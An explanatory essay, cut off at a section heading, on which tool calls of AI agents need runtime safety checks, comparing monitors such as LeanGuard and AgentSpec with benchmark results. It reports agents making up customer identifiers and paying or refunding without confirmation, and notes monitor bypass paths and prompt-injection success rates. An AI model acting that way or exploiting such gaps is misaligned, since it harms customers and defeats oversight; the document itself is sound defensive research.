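# Which Actions of an AI Agent Need a Safety Check When Its Tools Are User-Defined

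## Tools, states and the question of what to check

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using other programs, called tools, which might search a customer database or send an email. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and supplies arguments, and the software around the model carries it out. Since a call can delete a record or pay out money, many developers place a safety check in front of the tools. The check evaluates one or more rules for a call and returns a verdict: allow, deny, or ask a person. Evaluating every rule for every call can be slow, but skipping the wrong rule lets harmful calls through, so someone has to decide which calls need which checks. This is harder when users add their own tools, because the check's designer has never seen them.

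### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and other agents work in much the same way. The software sends the model a prompt with the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call. If it returns a call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model writes a message with no call. The user sees one request and one reply, but there may be hundreds of calls between them. Often the main product is what those calls did, such as the changes a coding agent made on the user's machine, rather than the reply.

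In this loop, a check can prevent harm only after the model has written the call and before the software runs it. The call is only text until it runs, after which money may already have left an account. The monitor is the program outside the model that intercepts calls at this point. Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, describes hooks that developers can use to block a call or alter it before it runs. If a hook blocks a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

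*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) defines the monitor's check as a function of the proposed call, the earlier calls and their results, the user's request and, where one exists, the tool specification. The check covers the current contents of the database only as far as earlier results happened to show them. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) adds a fresh snapshot of the records and treats the call itself as untrusted data. The snapshot matters because a model can write that a customer has agreed to something when the customer has not.

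### What user-defined tools change

With a fixed set of tools, a designer can decide for each one whether it needs a check, requiring one for refunds, for example, but not for order look-ups. A user-defined tool is one that the user or a third party wrote or connected, so the designer does not control what it does. According to Bolin, Codex takes tools from its own code, from OpenAI's programming interface and from the user, who usually connects them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which agents discover and call tools. The sandbox that Codex describes to the model covers only its own shell tool, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails. A server can also change the tools it provides in the middle of a conversation.

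A user-defined tool comes with little information. Bolin's example, a weather forecast tool, has only a name, a one-line description and two numeric parameters for latitude and longitude. Most people would guess that it only reads data, but nothing in those few lines rules out that it also stores every location on someone else's server. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, make the general point that a schema of names and parameters leaves out what a call does to the world. Anthropic's kit runs calls to custom tools one at a time by default, as it does with tools that modify state, unless the developer marks the tool as read-only. This cautious default is meant to prevent conflicts between simultaneous calls, not to catch harmful ones, but it addresses the same lack of information about what a tool does.

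A list of dangerous tools is thus a weak basis for safety checks. A rule that applies only to the refund tool misses a user's script that writes directly to the refunds table. A rule about refunds themselves would cover both, but stating it requires describing each call by what it changes.

### A call as a step between states

The state is everything a tool can read or change, including database rows, files, accounts, permissions and messages already sent. A tool call takes the world from a state *s* to a state *s′*, which is called a state transition. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) models calls this way, with *s′* = *s* for a tool that only reads. The idea is older than agents, and *On the difference between checking integrity constraints before or after updates* (Martinenghi, 2013) defines a database update as a mapping from one database to another. Because of this similarity,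 decades of work on database updates are relevant to tool calls.

Tool calls resemble database updates only in part. An update states its own effect, such as deleting a row, but a tool call gives only a name and arguments, and its effect depends on code that the monitor may never have access to. In the formal model in *AgentBoundary* (2026), each call produces a new state and an observation, and the agent's language model sees only the observation. A tool can return "done" whether it changed ten rows or none. The new state is also probabilistic, so the same call from the same starting state can end differently, for instance when a connection drops halfway. *AgentBoundary* applies its safety constraint to the transition that actually took place, which suits evaluation after the fact, but a monitor that acts before the call has to predict the transition.

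### Rules on states, transitions and sequences

A shop that uses an agent for customer service might require that no refund exceed the total of its order. This is a rule on a state, because a copy of the database at a single moment is enough to tell whether it holds. In database terminology, such a rule is an integrity constraint, or simply a constraint, and it must hold in every state.

The shop might also forbid anyone to increase a refund once it is recorded. Suppose an order cost 50 and has a refund of 20, and a call changes the refund to 30. Both amounts are below 50, so the state before the call, *s*, and the state after it, *s′*, are each valid on their own. This is a transition rule, because detecting the violation requires comparing the two states.

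Another rule requires the agent to verify the customer before it changes an order. The retail policy in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, has a rule of this kind: the agent must locate the customer's record by email, or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already supplied a user ID. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the identity check in its version of the policy, which also requires the agent to list the details of any database update and obtain an explicit yes before making it. A formula by He and colleagues expresses the verification rule: for every call *c* that writes to an order, there is an earlier call *c′* that looked the customer up.

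No single state can show whether the agent kept that rule. Two runs that cancel the same order, one with the look-up and one without, end in the same state because the look-up changes nothing. The rule is therefore a sequence rule, and the monitor needs a record of the calls to check it. Sankar and colleagues illustrate the distinction with airline examples. Cancelling a flight that has already departed conflicts with the current state, whereas cancelling a flight before looking up its details conflicts only with the history.

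*Simplified Integrity Checking for an Expressive Class of Denial Constraints* (Martinenghi, 2025) distinguishes static constraints, which apply to each state, from dynamic constraints, which limit how states may follow one another. For agents, it is useful to split the dynamic group further, because checking a transition rule requires two states, while checking a sequence rule may require the whole run. Counting the log of calls as part of the state would formally remove the distinction, but it would help little. Every look-up would then change the state by adding a line to the log, so a policy of skipping checks on calls that change nothing would never apply.

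### Soundness and economy

A scope is a decision about which rules to evaluate for which calls. It is sound if it never skips a check that could have failed, and economical if it runs few checks that could not have failed.

Both definitions use the words "could have", so a check can be necessary even if it rarely finds a violation. Most refund requests are probably modest, and comparing them with the order's total will nearly always end in "allow". The comparison is still necessary because a larger amount would have failed. It is unnecessary after a call that only displayed an order, because no arguments to that call could have produced a violation.

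Unlike soundness, which is all or nothing, economy is a matter of degree. Checking every call is sound but wasteful, and checking none is unsound if even one call can do harm. If a monitor evaluates four constraints on each of a hundred calls, and eighty of those calls are look-ups, 320 of its 400 checks could not have failed. Each check may require a database query or a request to a second model. If the verdict is "ask", a person has to respond, and someone who has to approve dozens of look-ups will probably stop reading the questions.

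Neither standard covers the quality of the rules. A sound scope still lets harm through if the list of rules omits an important one or if individual checks return wrong verdicts.

Soundness also depends on what one may assume about *s*. If some refund already exceeds its order's total, the constraint will still be false after a call that only displays an order. Skipping the check is harmless in the sense that the call did no damage, but the check would have failed. Database research excludes this case by assumption. In Martinenghi's formulation, the database satisfies all its constraints before a given update, and the problem is to determine whether it still does afterwards. This consistency assumption lets a monitor skip most of the work. It needs justification when the monitor is checking an agent, because other people and programs change the same records.

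A check can run before or after a tool call. A pre-test runs on the current state and predicts whether the state after the call will satisfy the constraints. A post-test runs on the new state, and if it fails, the software undoes the call. Martinenghi defines both for databases, where either is usually possible. With tools, a pre-test requires knowing what the call will do, and a post-test requires being able to undo it. A monitor can pre-test a payment made through a well-documented tool, but the payment may be impossible to undo. If an unfamiliar script runs inside a database transaction, the monitor can't predict its effects but can roll them back after a failed post-test. The monitor may be unable to use either test on an unfamiliar script that emails customers.

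### A retail agent

A small version of the shop is enough to compare scopes. Its state has four kinds of record. An order *o* has a customer *c* and a total *t*. A refund *r* has an amount *x* and the number of its order. The shop also keeps a dated copy of each message it sends and a dated entry for each customer who has opted out of advertising. Each of the four constraints on this state forbids a combination of records, a form that Martinenghi (2025) calls a denial.

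| Constraint | What must never occur |
|---|---|
| C1: no refund exceeds its order's total | a refund of *x* on an order with total *t*, where *x* > *t* |
| C2: at most one refund per order | two different refunds on the same order |
| C3: every refund refers to an existing order | a refund whose order number matches no order |
| C4: no offer message to a customer who has opted out | an offer to *c* dated later than *c*'s opt-out |

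C4 needs dates because, without them, a customer's opting out today would turn last month's proper offer into a violation. C4 also differs from the rest because the database can store an improper offer without contradiction, and the violation is the act of sending it. A monitor for an agent should prevent this kind of violation, since a sent message can't be taken back, whereas database authors often treat it as something to report to an administrator.

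The agent has six tools. `get_order` returns an order with its refunds and changes nothing. `issue_refund` records a refund of a given amount against an order and pays it out. `lower_order_total` reduces an order's total, for example after a pricing mistake. `delete_order` removes the order's record but leaves any refunds in place. `send_offer` sends a customer a promotional message and files a copy. A shop employee wrote the last tool, `sync_records`, and connected it to the agent. Its description is "Brings shop records up to date." The designer of the monitor has not read its code, so as far as the designer knows, it may copy stock levels from a warehouse, merge duplicate orders, or write to customers about the result.

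Even for the five familiar tools, names are a poor guide to whether a call is safe. For example, if an order of 50 has a refund of 40, lowering the total to 30 breaks C1 even though the refund doesn't change. The transition rule and the sequence rule above also apply to this shop: nobody may raise a recorded refund, and the agent must verify the customer before it changes an order. The shop's own software performs the verification, and the monitor logs it.

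### Four answers

The simplest option is to check every call before it runs, as Sankar and colleagues do. Checking only the calls that change state requires fewer checks, but every tool then needs a label, such as the "read", "write" and "destructive" labels that Kovalenko and Redchych use. Since the 1980s, database researchers have worked on a still narrower method, which checks only the rules that a given kind of change could break. Martinenghi extends this method to more complex constraints. When a rule concerns order, as with verifying the customer, a system can check sequences of calls, as He and colleagues do both for a plan before its first call and for each call against the ones already made.

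## The case for checking every call

To justify letting the agent call `sync_records` unchecked, the designer would have to know that no arguments, and no state of the shop's records, could lead the script to break a rule. Skipping the check based on the tool's name and description means guessing what code the designer hasn't read will do. Relying on a label is still a guess, because whoever wrote the label may be wrong. If the monitor checks every call, nobody has to guess which calls are harmless.

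Wrongly skipping a check is also worse than spending some time on a needless one, because it can let through a payment or an email that nobody can take back.

The monitor can refuse a call to an unknown tool, ask a person about it or, where the effects can be undone, run a post-test, but only if the call reaches it. Even then, it cannot run a pre-test, because checking the call does not reveal what the tool does.

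### Complete mediation

Security engineers call this principle complete mediation. It requires every access to a protected object to pass through the authorization that governs it. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* (2012) recounts that Jerome Saltzer listed five design principles in a 1974 article on Multics, an early multi-user computer system, and that he and Michael Schroeder expanded the article a year later into a tutorial, "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems". *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies complete mediation to agents, with a gate that checks each operation before executing it. Such a gate is a reference monitor, a concept from the early 1970s, and it mediates completely only if the agent has no other way to act.

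That condition is hard to meet. Smith's *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012) counts complete mediation among the principles that "have failed to thrive", while others from the same list, such as least privilege, became standard practice. *Governed MCP* (2026) shows how easily a designer can overestimate coverage. It places the monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and its first version claimed the monitor covered all 123 paths by which an agent could act. The current version withdraws that claim and reports that six paths through ordinary system calls still bypassed the monitor, although measurements confirmed full coverage for MCP tools and for the functions the kernel offers to sandboxed programs.

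Checking every call to a user-defined tool can still miss changes the tool makes. The 1975 principle applies to each access to an object, but an agent's monitor checks tool calls. One call to `sync_records` might make a thousand changes to the refunds table using the script's own database password, and the monitor would check only the call. To check the changes too, the shop would need a second check at the database, or a sandbox that lets the script reach the records only through the monitor.

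### AgentSpec: trigger, predicate, enforcement

AgentSpec, a small language for safety rules (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), is an early monitor of this kind for language-model agents. Each rule has a trigger, such as an imminent bank transfer, and one or more predicates, which are conditions written as code. If the trigger occurs and all the predicates are true, AgentSpec enforces the rule. For example, one rule makes the agent stop and ask the user before it transfers money to anyone who is not a verified family member. Other rules can end the task, run a fixed action or have the model reconsider. In tests on household robot tasks, hand-written rules stopped the agent from carrying out any of the hazardous instructions in ten categories, while its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

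AgentSpec intercepts each action before it runs, but it allows any action that matches no rule. This default has the same weakness as a list of dangerous tools when tools are user-defined, because a user's script can move money without triggering a rule about transfers.

### LeanGuard, step by step

LeanGuard, the monitor Sankar and colleagues built, has the opposite default and blocks any call its policy does not authorize. The policy is a program in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Suppose the shop used LeanGuard, and its agent proposed a refund of 40 on an order of 50.

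LeanGuard first collects evidence. A program called the domain adapter takes a snapshot of the database, validates the call's arguments and derives the facts that the rules need, which here would include the order's total, its owner and any earlier refund. A journal supplies earlier calls and their outcomes. Text in a tool's output never counts as evidence, so a note in the order record can't establish that the customer approved the refund. If a rule requires approval, the customer gives it on a trusted screen, and it covers only that exact call in that state of the records.

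LeanGuard then evaluates the rules that apply to the call. A permit places the call in an authorized class, for example refunds by the customer service agent. A requirement states something that must also be true, such as that the customer owns the order, and it can refer to earlier events as well as to current records. A forbid blocks the call whatever the permits allow. The decision follows this formula:

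allow ⇔ (∃*p* ∈ *P*: *p*(*c*)) ∧ (∀*r* ∈ *R*: *r*(*c*)) ∧ (∀*f* ∈ *F*: ¬*f*(*c*)) ∧ ErrorFree(*c*)

Here *c* is the call together with its evidence and history, and *P*, *R* and *F* are the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to it. LeanGuard allows the call exactly when at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no forbid holds, and everything relevant evaluates without error.

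The first condition matters most for user-defined tools. If nobody has written a permit for `sync_records`, *P* is empty, so no permit can hold and LeanGuard refuses the call. Of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped on τ²-bench, 534 were to tools for which the policy had no permit. Nearly all of those 534 came from telecom agents trying to operate the customer's own phone.

The last condition covers missing evidence. Suppose a forbid rule blocks a refund if the order already has one, but the adapter cannot read the refunds table. LeanGuard treats the failed read as an error and denies the call. If it treated the failed read as no earlier refund, the rule's condition would be false and LeanGuard would allow the call.

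Once LeanGuard allows a call, it writes a reservation in the journal before the tool runs. If the connection drops after the shop has paid a refund but before the agent gets confirmation, the journal still shows the refund as under way, so the agent cannot simply retry and pay twice.

Sankar and colleagues prove that this procedure is sound, meaning that whenever LeanGuard returns "allow", the call, its evidence and its history satisfy the formula. The proof defines what the rules mean independently of the program that evaluates them. Lean checks the proof when it builds the policy, so the proof check doesn't delay any calls. The agent therefore cannot cause a transition that the policy denies, provided that the observations accurately reflect the environment and every consequential tool call passes through the monitor.

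Both assumptions can fail. The first can fail if the adapter reads an out-of-date copy of the orders. In the experiments on τ²-bench, a model stood in for the trusted confirmation screen and sometimes produced wrong evidence, such as an approval that left out the customer's payment limit. The second assumption is complete mediation again, and it fails if `sync_records` can call other tools directly.

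The theorem also applies to the information available to LeanGuard before a call, not to the state after it. If the shop's permit for `sync_records` required only that the customer be verified, LeanGuard could correctly allow the call and the script could still delete every order. A policy therefore needs some description of what each tool does. For one of their two benchmarks, Sankar and colleagues reviewed 199 tools and wrote a contract for each, stating which arguments the tool accepts and which resources it affects. Even so, LeanGuard stopped 5,792 calls because it could not determine their effect. Almost half were general shell commands, which can do nearly anything.

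### What LeanGuard prevented

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench. Each model attempted every task once without a guard, once with LeanGuard returning only a refusal, and once with LeanGuard also returning the violated rule and a hint. The agents made at least 33 state-changing calls that the policy forbids in the 1,390 unguarded runs, and none in the runs with LeanGuard.

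The zero is guaranteed because LeanGuard runs only the calls that its policy allows. The 33 is more informative, but it is a lower bound because it comes from replaying the unguarded runs, and a replay cannot show whether a customer had consented. In the guarded runs, LeanGuard stopped 338 writes for lack of the customer's confirmation, so the true number of forbidden calls without a guard may be much higher. One of the tested models also judged the runs against the benchmark's full policy and found violations in 9.7% of unguarded runs, 5.6% of runs with bare refusals and 6.5% of runs with feedback. This judge sometimes ignored evidence that LeanGuard had used, but it also found real gaps in the Lean policy, such as the lack of a rule against premature transfers to a human agent.

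Task success fell from 72.7% without a guard to 68.9% with refusals that gave no feedback, a statistically significant drop. With feedback, it was 70.9%, not significantly different from the unguarded rate. Feedback helps because an agent that knows which condition it failed can sometimes meet it, for instance by asking the customer to confirm. Still, agents recovered only 9.1% of denied actions with feedback, compared with 5.5% without it.

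The effect of feedback also varied by domain. Success fell by 7.9 percentage points in retail but rose by about 2.5 points in both airline and telecom. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Reason Less, Verify More*. They placed four fixed checks in front of the tools that write to τ²-bench's airline database, and the success rate of gpt-4o-mini, a small model, rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second run with three times as many trials showed nearly the same gain. The airline tools carry out cancellations that the policy forbids, and a single forbidden cancellation leaves the database wrong and fails the task. The retail tools already reject most improper calls, so similar checks added little there.

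A script that a shop employee wrote for convenience is probably more like the airline tools: it does what the caller asks without checking company policy. If so, a monitor helps more with user-defined tools than with well-built official ones. But the checks have to be good. In Reddy and colleagues' experiment, one check produced almost all of the gain and was right all 161 times it blocked a call, while another was right only 5% of the time.

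### Why benign tasks failed on DTap

The other benchmark, DTap, tests agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker's instructions reach the model directly or through material it reads during a task. With LeanGuard, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the success rate on benign tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Taken alone, that drop would be a strong argument against checking every call.

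The cause was the permissions in this deployment. For DTap, LeanGuard requires a grant for every effect of a call, and Sankar and colleagues gave the agents grants to read the customer's records and public data, but none to write anything. An agent asked to book a trip could look up flights but not book one. A grant to make bookings would have let it complete the task. Checking fewer calls would not have helped, because LeanGuard would have refused the booking even if it had checked only bookings.

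The individual failures support this explanation. Agents failed 1,918 benign cases with LeanGuard that they had solved without a guard. In 992 of these, all medical, LeanGuard blocked the patient's registration, so later steps had no patient to work on. In 810 of the other 926, the first problem was a write that lacked a grant or an approval. In telecom, where benign tasks rarely need writes, benign success was 75.1% without LeanGuard and 75.3% with it, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

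The missing grants also inflate the protection figures. Direct attacks never succeeded in the travel, finance and legal domains, but an agent without permission to write anything is easy to protect from attacks that need a write. The results do not show how well LeanGuard would protect a travel agent that had the permissions it needs to do its job. In all 289 attacks that succeeded despite LeanGuard, it had allowed no call that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's reply, for example a false diagnosis or a request for card details. Different grants would not remove this limit, because a monitor of tool calls does not examine replies.

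### The cost of asking a second model

The main objection to checking every call is the overhead. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) measured this overhead on τ-bench with two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, over 2,970 runs of airline and retail tasks. In the baseline, the model's calls ran immediately. In the guarded versions, the same model played three roles on each turn: a planner chose the next step, an actor wrote the call or reply, and a verifier approved or rejected it. After a rejection, the actor could revise its proposal, with a limit of three attempts.

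The guarded versions made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. For GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, the average rose from about 32,500 tokens per run to 90,100 when the verifier also had the policy rules. Tokens grew faster than calls because each plan and verdict lengthened the history that the model read afterwards. Repeated rejections added to this growth in the runs that used the most tokens. One of the guarded versions of GLM-4-9B averaged 130,000 tokens on airline tasks, but 5% of its runs used at least 355,000.

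The extra checking helped little. In retail, the GPT-OSS-20B verifier rejected 94% of the improper calls it checked, yet almost no run both finished the task and followed all the rules. Most of the violations there involved identifiers the agent made up. In one run, a customer declined to give personal details, and the agent looked up "John Doe, 12345" instead, which the system accepted.

Checking also looks worse when tasks have a short turn limit. After five turns, GPT-OSS-20B had solved 16.0% of the airline tasks without a guard and 9.3% with the policy-aware verifier, but by the fifteenth turn the figures were 22.7% and 22.0%. A longer limit did not solve the main problem, which was that agents could not find a permitted alternative after a rejection. In a separate test on retail tasks, success rose from 3.2% with 15 turns to 5.2% with 30, and stayed there with up to 80.

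These figures measure one high-overhead way of checking. Part of the overhead comes from the planner, which the baseline lacks, and the study didn't test a planner without a verifier, so we can't tell how much each adds. The verifier was also a language model judging text, which is a poor way to find out whether an identifier came from the customer or the agent made it up. Sah and colleagues suggest that a program should trace each identifier to an earlier result and reject those with no source.

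### What compiled rules cost

A rule that a program can evaluate directly needs no second model. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compared two guards on the airline tasks of τ²-bench: fixed rules translated from the written policy once, in advance, and a language model that read the whole conversation before each state-changing call. Runs averaged 21.3 seconds with the rules, 37.1 seconds with the model, and 20.1 seconds with no guard. Task success did not differ significantly between the two guards.

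Measurements on other hardware and tasks show a similar gap. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) has a model review every tool call and explain its verdict, which added 1.57 seconds to steps that took the agent 3.75 seconds. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) timed several guards for robots and found almost no delay from AgentSpec's rules. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses fixed checks for most actions and a language model for the uncertain ones.

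| Check | Who or what decides | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in Yu and colleagues | Program | 3 microseconds per decision |
| AgentSpec in Wang and colleagues | Program | 1.1 to 2.8 milliseconds per evaluation |
| Fixed checks in *Agent-Sentry* | Program | under 10 milliseconds per run |
| Llama Guard in *SAFETY SENTRY* | Small model, verdict only | 0.15 seconds per step |
| Judge in *Agent-Sentry* | Language model | 1.2 seconds per call |
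| RoboSafe in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* | Language model, for every robot action | 22.81 seconds per run |

Time is therefore a weak reason to skip calls when a program can evaluate the rules. The smallest figure, three microseconds, excludes the time needed to gather facts, because the rules in *NOMOS* use facts that the monitor has already gathered from tool results and the user's messages. LeanGuard takes a new snapshot of the database for each call, which requires at least one query and probably takes far longer than three microseconds.

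Some rules are also hard to compile into code. C4 forbids offers to customers who have opted out. A program can enforce this for `send_offer`, but a language model may be needed to decide whether a freely written email amounts to an offer. The model doesn't have to be run on every call. *Agent-Sentry* sends only 3.1% of the agent's actions to its judge, which brings the average delay to 0.073 seconds per run, compared with 2.4 seconds if the judge reviewed them all.

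### Intercepting calls and evaluating rules

The argument from unknown behaviour requires the monitor to intercept every call, but not to evaluate every rule each time. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction between mediation (being present at every step) and enforcement (intervening). It argues that presence is useful even when the monitor doesn't intervene, because later decisions depend on a full record of what happened. In the shop, a look-up changes no record, but the agent's next call may be allowed only because the look-up came first.

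The monitors described above already work this way. AgentSpec evaluates a rule only when its trigger occurs, Yu and colleagues attach each rule to named tools, and LeanGuard's formula covers only the rules that apply to the call. In the earlier example of a hundred calls, a monitor that intercepts every call but skips the checks on look-ups runs only 80 of the 400 checks.

Evaluating every rule on every call is wasteful and can also be wrong. When Yu and colleagues had a language model turn the retail policy into rules, one draft blocked all tools until the agent had authenticated the customer. This included the two look-ups that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past the first step. In the airline domain, a draft rule required the customer's confirmation before eight tools that only read or calculate. An automatic test caught both mistakes before the rules went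 into use.

Attaching a rule to too few calls is the more dangerous mistake, and it is easy to make with user-defined tools. In another of Yu and colleagues' experiments, on an office messaging system, a rule against unknown recipients checked for an argument called "recipient". Some tools had no such argument, so the rule never applied to them, and attackers got a harmful call through in 15 of 105 attempts. When the researchers switched to a broader rule that checked any argument naming a target, no attack got through, but the agent's success on legitimate tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

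The monitor had intercepted all of those harmful calls but allowed them because it matched the wrong rule to the tool. The designer can work out which constraints each of the shop's five familiar tools could break, but can't do this for `sync_records`, so the monitor has to treat a call to it as able to break any constraint.

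## The case for checking only calls that change state

A call to `get_order` does not change the shop's records. If the monitor can recognize such calls, it can let them through and check only the calls that change something.

Checking only calls that change state would eliminate a large share of the checks. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) sorted the calls in one part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool use. Of the 1,142 calls in the reference solutions, 532 only read state. Agents also read more than the solutions require. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 543 extra calls, of which 459 were reads.

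### The argument and its premises

Let *C* be a constraint and *C*(*s*) its truth value in state *s*. If a call is read-only, the state after it, *s′*, equals *s*, so *C*(*s′*) = *C*(*s*), and the call cannot turn the constraint from true to false. This holds for any constraint, so the monitor can decide which calls to check using only whether each tool is read-only. The argument assumes that the skipped calls really are read-only and that every constraint depends only on the current state.

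Whether a call is read-only depends on what counts as state. Kovalenko and Redchych ran all 128 functions of the benchmark in its own simulators and compared the state before and after each call. They classed `get_flight_cost` as a read because they left out of the comparison the price quote it stores, which the booking function later uses. They classed `cd`, which switches to another folder, as a write because it changes where later commands act, even though it alters no file. Treating `get_flight_cost` as a read doesn't weaken the argument as long as no constraint refers to quotes. If one did, the monitor would have to treat the function as a write.

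The second premise fails for some ordinary rules. It holds for the shop's transition rule, because if the two states are identical, nobody has raised a refund. It also holds for the rule that the agent must verify the customer before changing an order, since that rule restricts only changes. But if the shop also forbids the agent to open an order before verifying the customer, `get_order` can break that rule without changing any record. Privacy rules are often like this, because reading a record doesn't change it. A monitor that skips reads cannot enforce such rules, and it will also miss harm that builds up over several reads.

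### Effect classes

To use the exemption, the monitor needs a label for each tool. EffectWorld, which Kovalenko and Redchych published in October 2026, has a detailed set of labels. It is a simulated office and online store for training and testing small language models. Every tool in it declares one of four effects, and each effect implies a rule for the agent. By these definitions, the retail agent's tools would fall into the following classes:

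| Class | What a call does | Retail agent's tools | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | computes a result from its arguments alone | none (working out a date would be an example) | do not call it if the answer is already known |
| Read | looks at the state without changing it | `get_order` | do not repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | changes the state in a way that someone can correct later | `lower_order_total` | read the record before changing it |
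| Destructive | deletes data, reaches other people or moves money | `issue_refund`, `delete_order`, `send_offer` | propose the call and wait for the user to confirm |

`sync_records` has no known class, and the cautious choice is to treat it as destructive.

The two rules that prevent harm both apply to calls that change state. The rules for pure and read calls only prevent waste, so a monitor can skip checking those calls without losing any of this scheme's protection against harm. It still has to log reads, because the rule for writes requires an earlier read of the same record.

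Sending an email adds only one message to the sender's mailbox, which is no bigger a change in the data than creating a calendar entry. Kovalenko and Redchych still classify it as destructive because of its consequences, since deleting the stored copy doesn't change the fact that the recipient has read the email. `send_offer` is destructive for the same reason.

Destructive calls need confirmation, but *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) estimates that 90% of destructive MCP tools have no confirmation step on the server that provides them. The agent or the monitor therefore has to ask for confirmation.

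A program can tell whether a tool reads or writes by running it and comparing the state before and after, but deciding whether a write is destructive takes judgment. Two people and two language models labelled the benchmark functions for Kovalenko and Redchych, and all four agreed on 38 of the 49 that change state. Both people labelled removing an empty folder as destructive but not overwriting a file's contents, and both models did the reverse. The final list of destructive functions includes all 24 that at least one of the four labelled destructive. By one person's labels, Claude Haiku 5.5 made 70 destructive calls that the tasks did not require, but by the final labels it made 201. Exempting only reads avoids this dispute, whereas a monitor that checked only destructive calls would depend on how the functions were labelled.

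*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) uses the classes read, write and commit, and defines the top one slightly differently. A commit is a change that is irreversible or reaches beyond the caller's own scope, such as publishing content to all of a company's stores, and it always requires a preview first.

### Idempotence and footprints

Tools in EffectWorld have two more labels. The first marks whether a call is idempotent, meaning that making it twice with the same arguments leaves the same state as making it once. If *f* is the change the call makes to a state *s*, then *f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*).

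Whether a call is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect, does not depend on its effect class. Deleting an order is destructive but idempotent, because there is nothing left to delete the second time. Adding an item to a cart is an ordinary write, but repeating it adds a second item. After a dropped connection, the agent can safely repeat `delete_order` but not `issue_refund`. Agents in EffectWorld must therefore never repeat a non-idempotent write.

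The second label is the footprint, the set of resources that a call reads and writes. The tool's author usually gives it as a pattern over the arguments. In EffectWorld, `update_event` reads and writes `event:{event_id}`, the calendar event named in the call, while `find_events` reads `event:*`, which covers all calendar events. If an argument is still unknown, a wildcard takes its place. Footprints show whether two calls can affect each other. For example, lowering the total of order 17 doesn't affect a look-up of order 18. Footprints also show whether the agent read a record before changing it, which the effect class alone can't show.

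With all three labels, a program can judge a whole run without a language model. Kovalenko and Redchych call a run effect-safe if the user confirmed every destructive call beforehand and the agent never repeated a non-idempotent write and read each record before changing it. Their program replays the calls and compares them with the labels.

The idea comes from programming languages. In *Types and Effects*, Lucassen (1987) proposed giving every expression in a program an effect as well as a type. The type describes the value the expression returns, and the effect describes which regions of the program's state the expression may read or change. These regions correspond to the footprints of tools. Lucassen and Gifford (1988) presented such a system in *Polymorphic Effect Systems*.

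Lucassen faced a problem much like that of user-defined tools. A program can receive a procedure as an argument, so the compiler cannot know which code a call will run. Lucassen had programmers declare effects at certain points and had the compiler verify the declarations. MCP includes only the declarations. A tool's author can mark it as read-only, destructive or idempotent, but the standard defines these marks as hints, which may be wrong.

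### Who should apply the labels

An agent that understood the labels might not need a monitor to apply them. Kovalenko and Redchych tested this by training small open models on correct runs from the simulated office, in which the agent always asks for confirmation before a destructive call. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks. After training, it made none, and its success rate rose from 53% to 99%.

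They then gave the models the online store, whose 17 tools had not appeared in training. Qwen3-4B completed 79% of the 547 tasks, compared with 74% before training, and a version trained on cleaner data completed 83%. Both trained versions also used far less text. But the first paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 37 times and the second 24 times, compared with 7 times before training. When the task was to buy an item, the trained versions paid without asking in about half or more of the cases. They also tended to change a delivery address without first reading the order. Unconfirmed destructive calls also increased in three other models, from one or two before training to between 6 and 45 after it.

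The models' efficient habits carried over to new tools, but their careful ones did only partly. Kovalenko and Redchych attribute this to the training data, which showed each tool's name, description and parameters but not its effect class. The models apparently learned to ask before using particular tools rather than before destructive calls in general. Adding effect-class labels to the descriptions and renaming tools in a third of the office examples reduced the unconfirmed calls only from 24 to 19, a difference that could be due to chance.

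Showing labels to models without special training did no better. Kovalenko and Redchych added MCP-style labels to the tool descriptions for eight models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, and found no measurable change in behaviour. Destructive calls that the tasks didn't require fell slightly for three models and rose for five. The prompt did not tell the models to use the labels, so an explicit instruction might have worked better.

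In a separate run, a simulated user was available to answer questions, but Haiku obtained a "yes" before only 53 of its 1,402 destructive calls. This is partly excusable because the user in this benchmark has often explicitly asked for the deletion or purchase. Still, a company that requires confirmation cannot rely on the model to ask for it. A monitor that checks for the label "destructive" will pause every call to a tool with that label, whatever the tool's name.

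### How exempting reads affects false alarms

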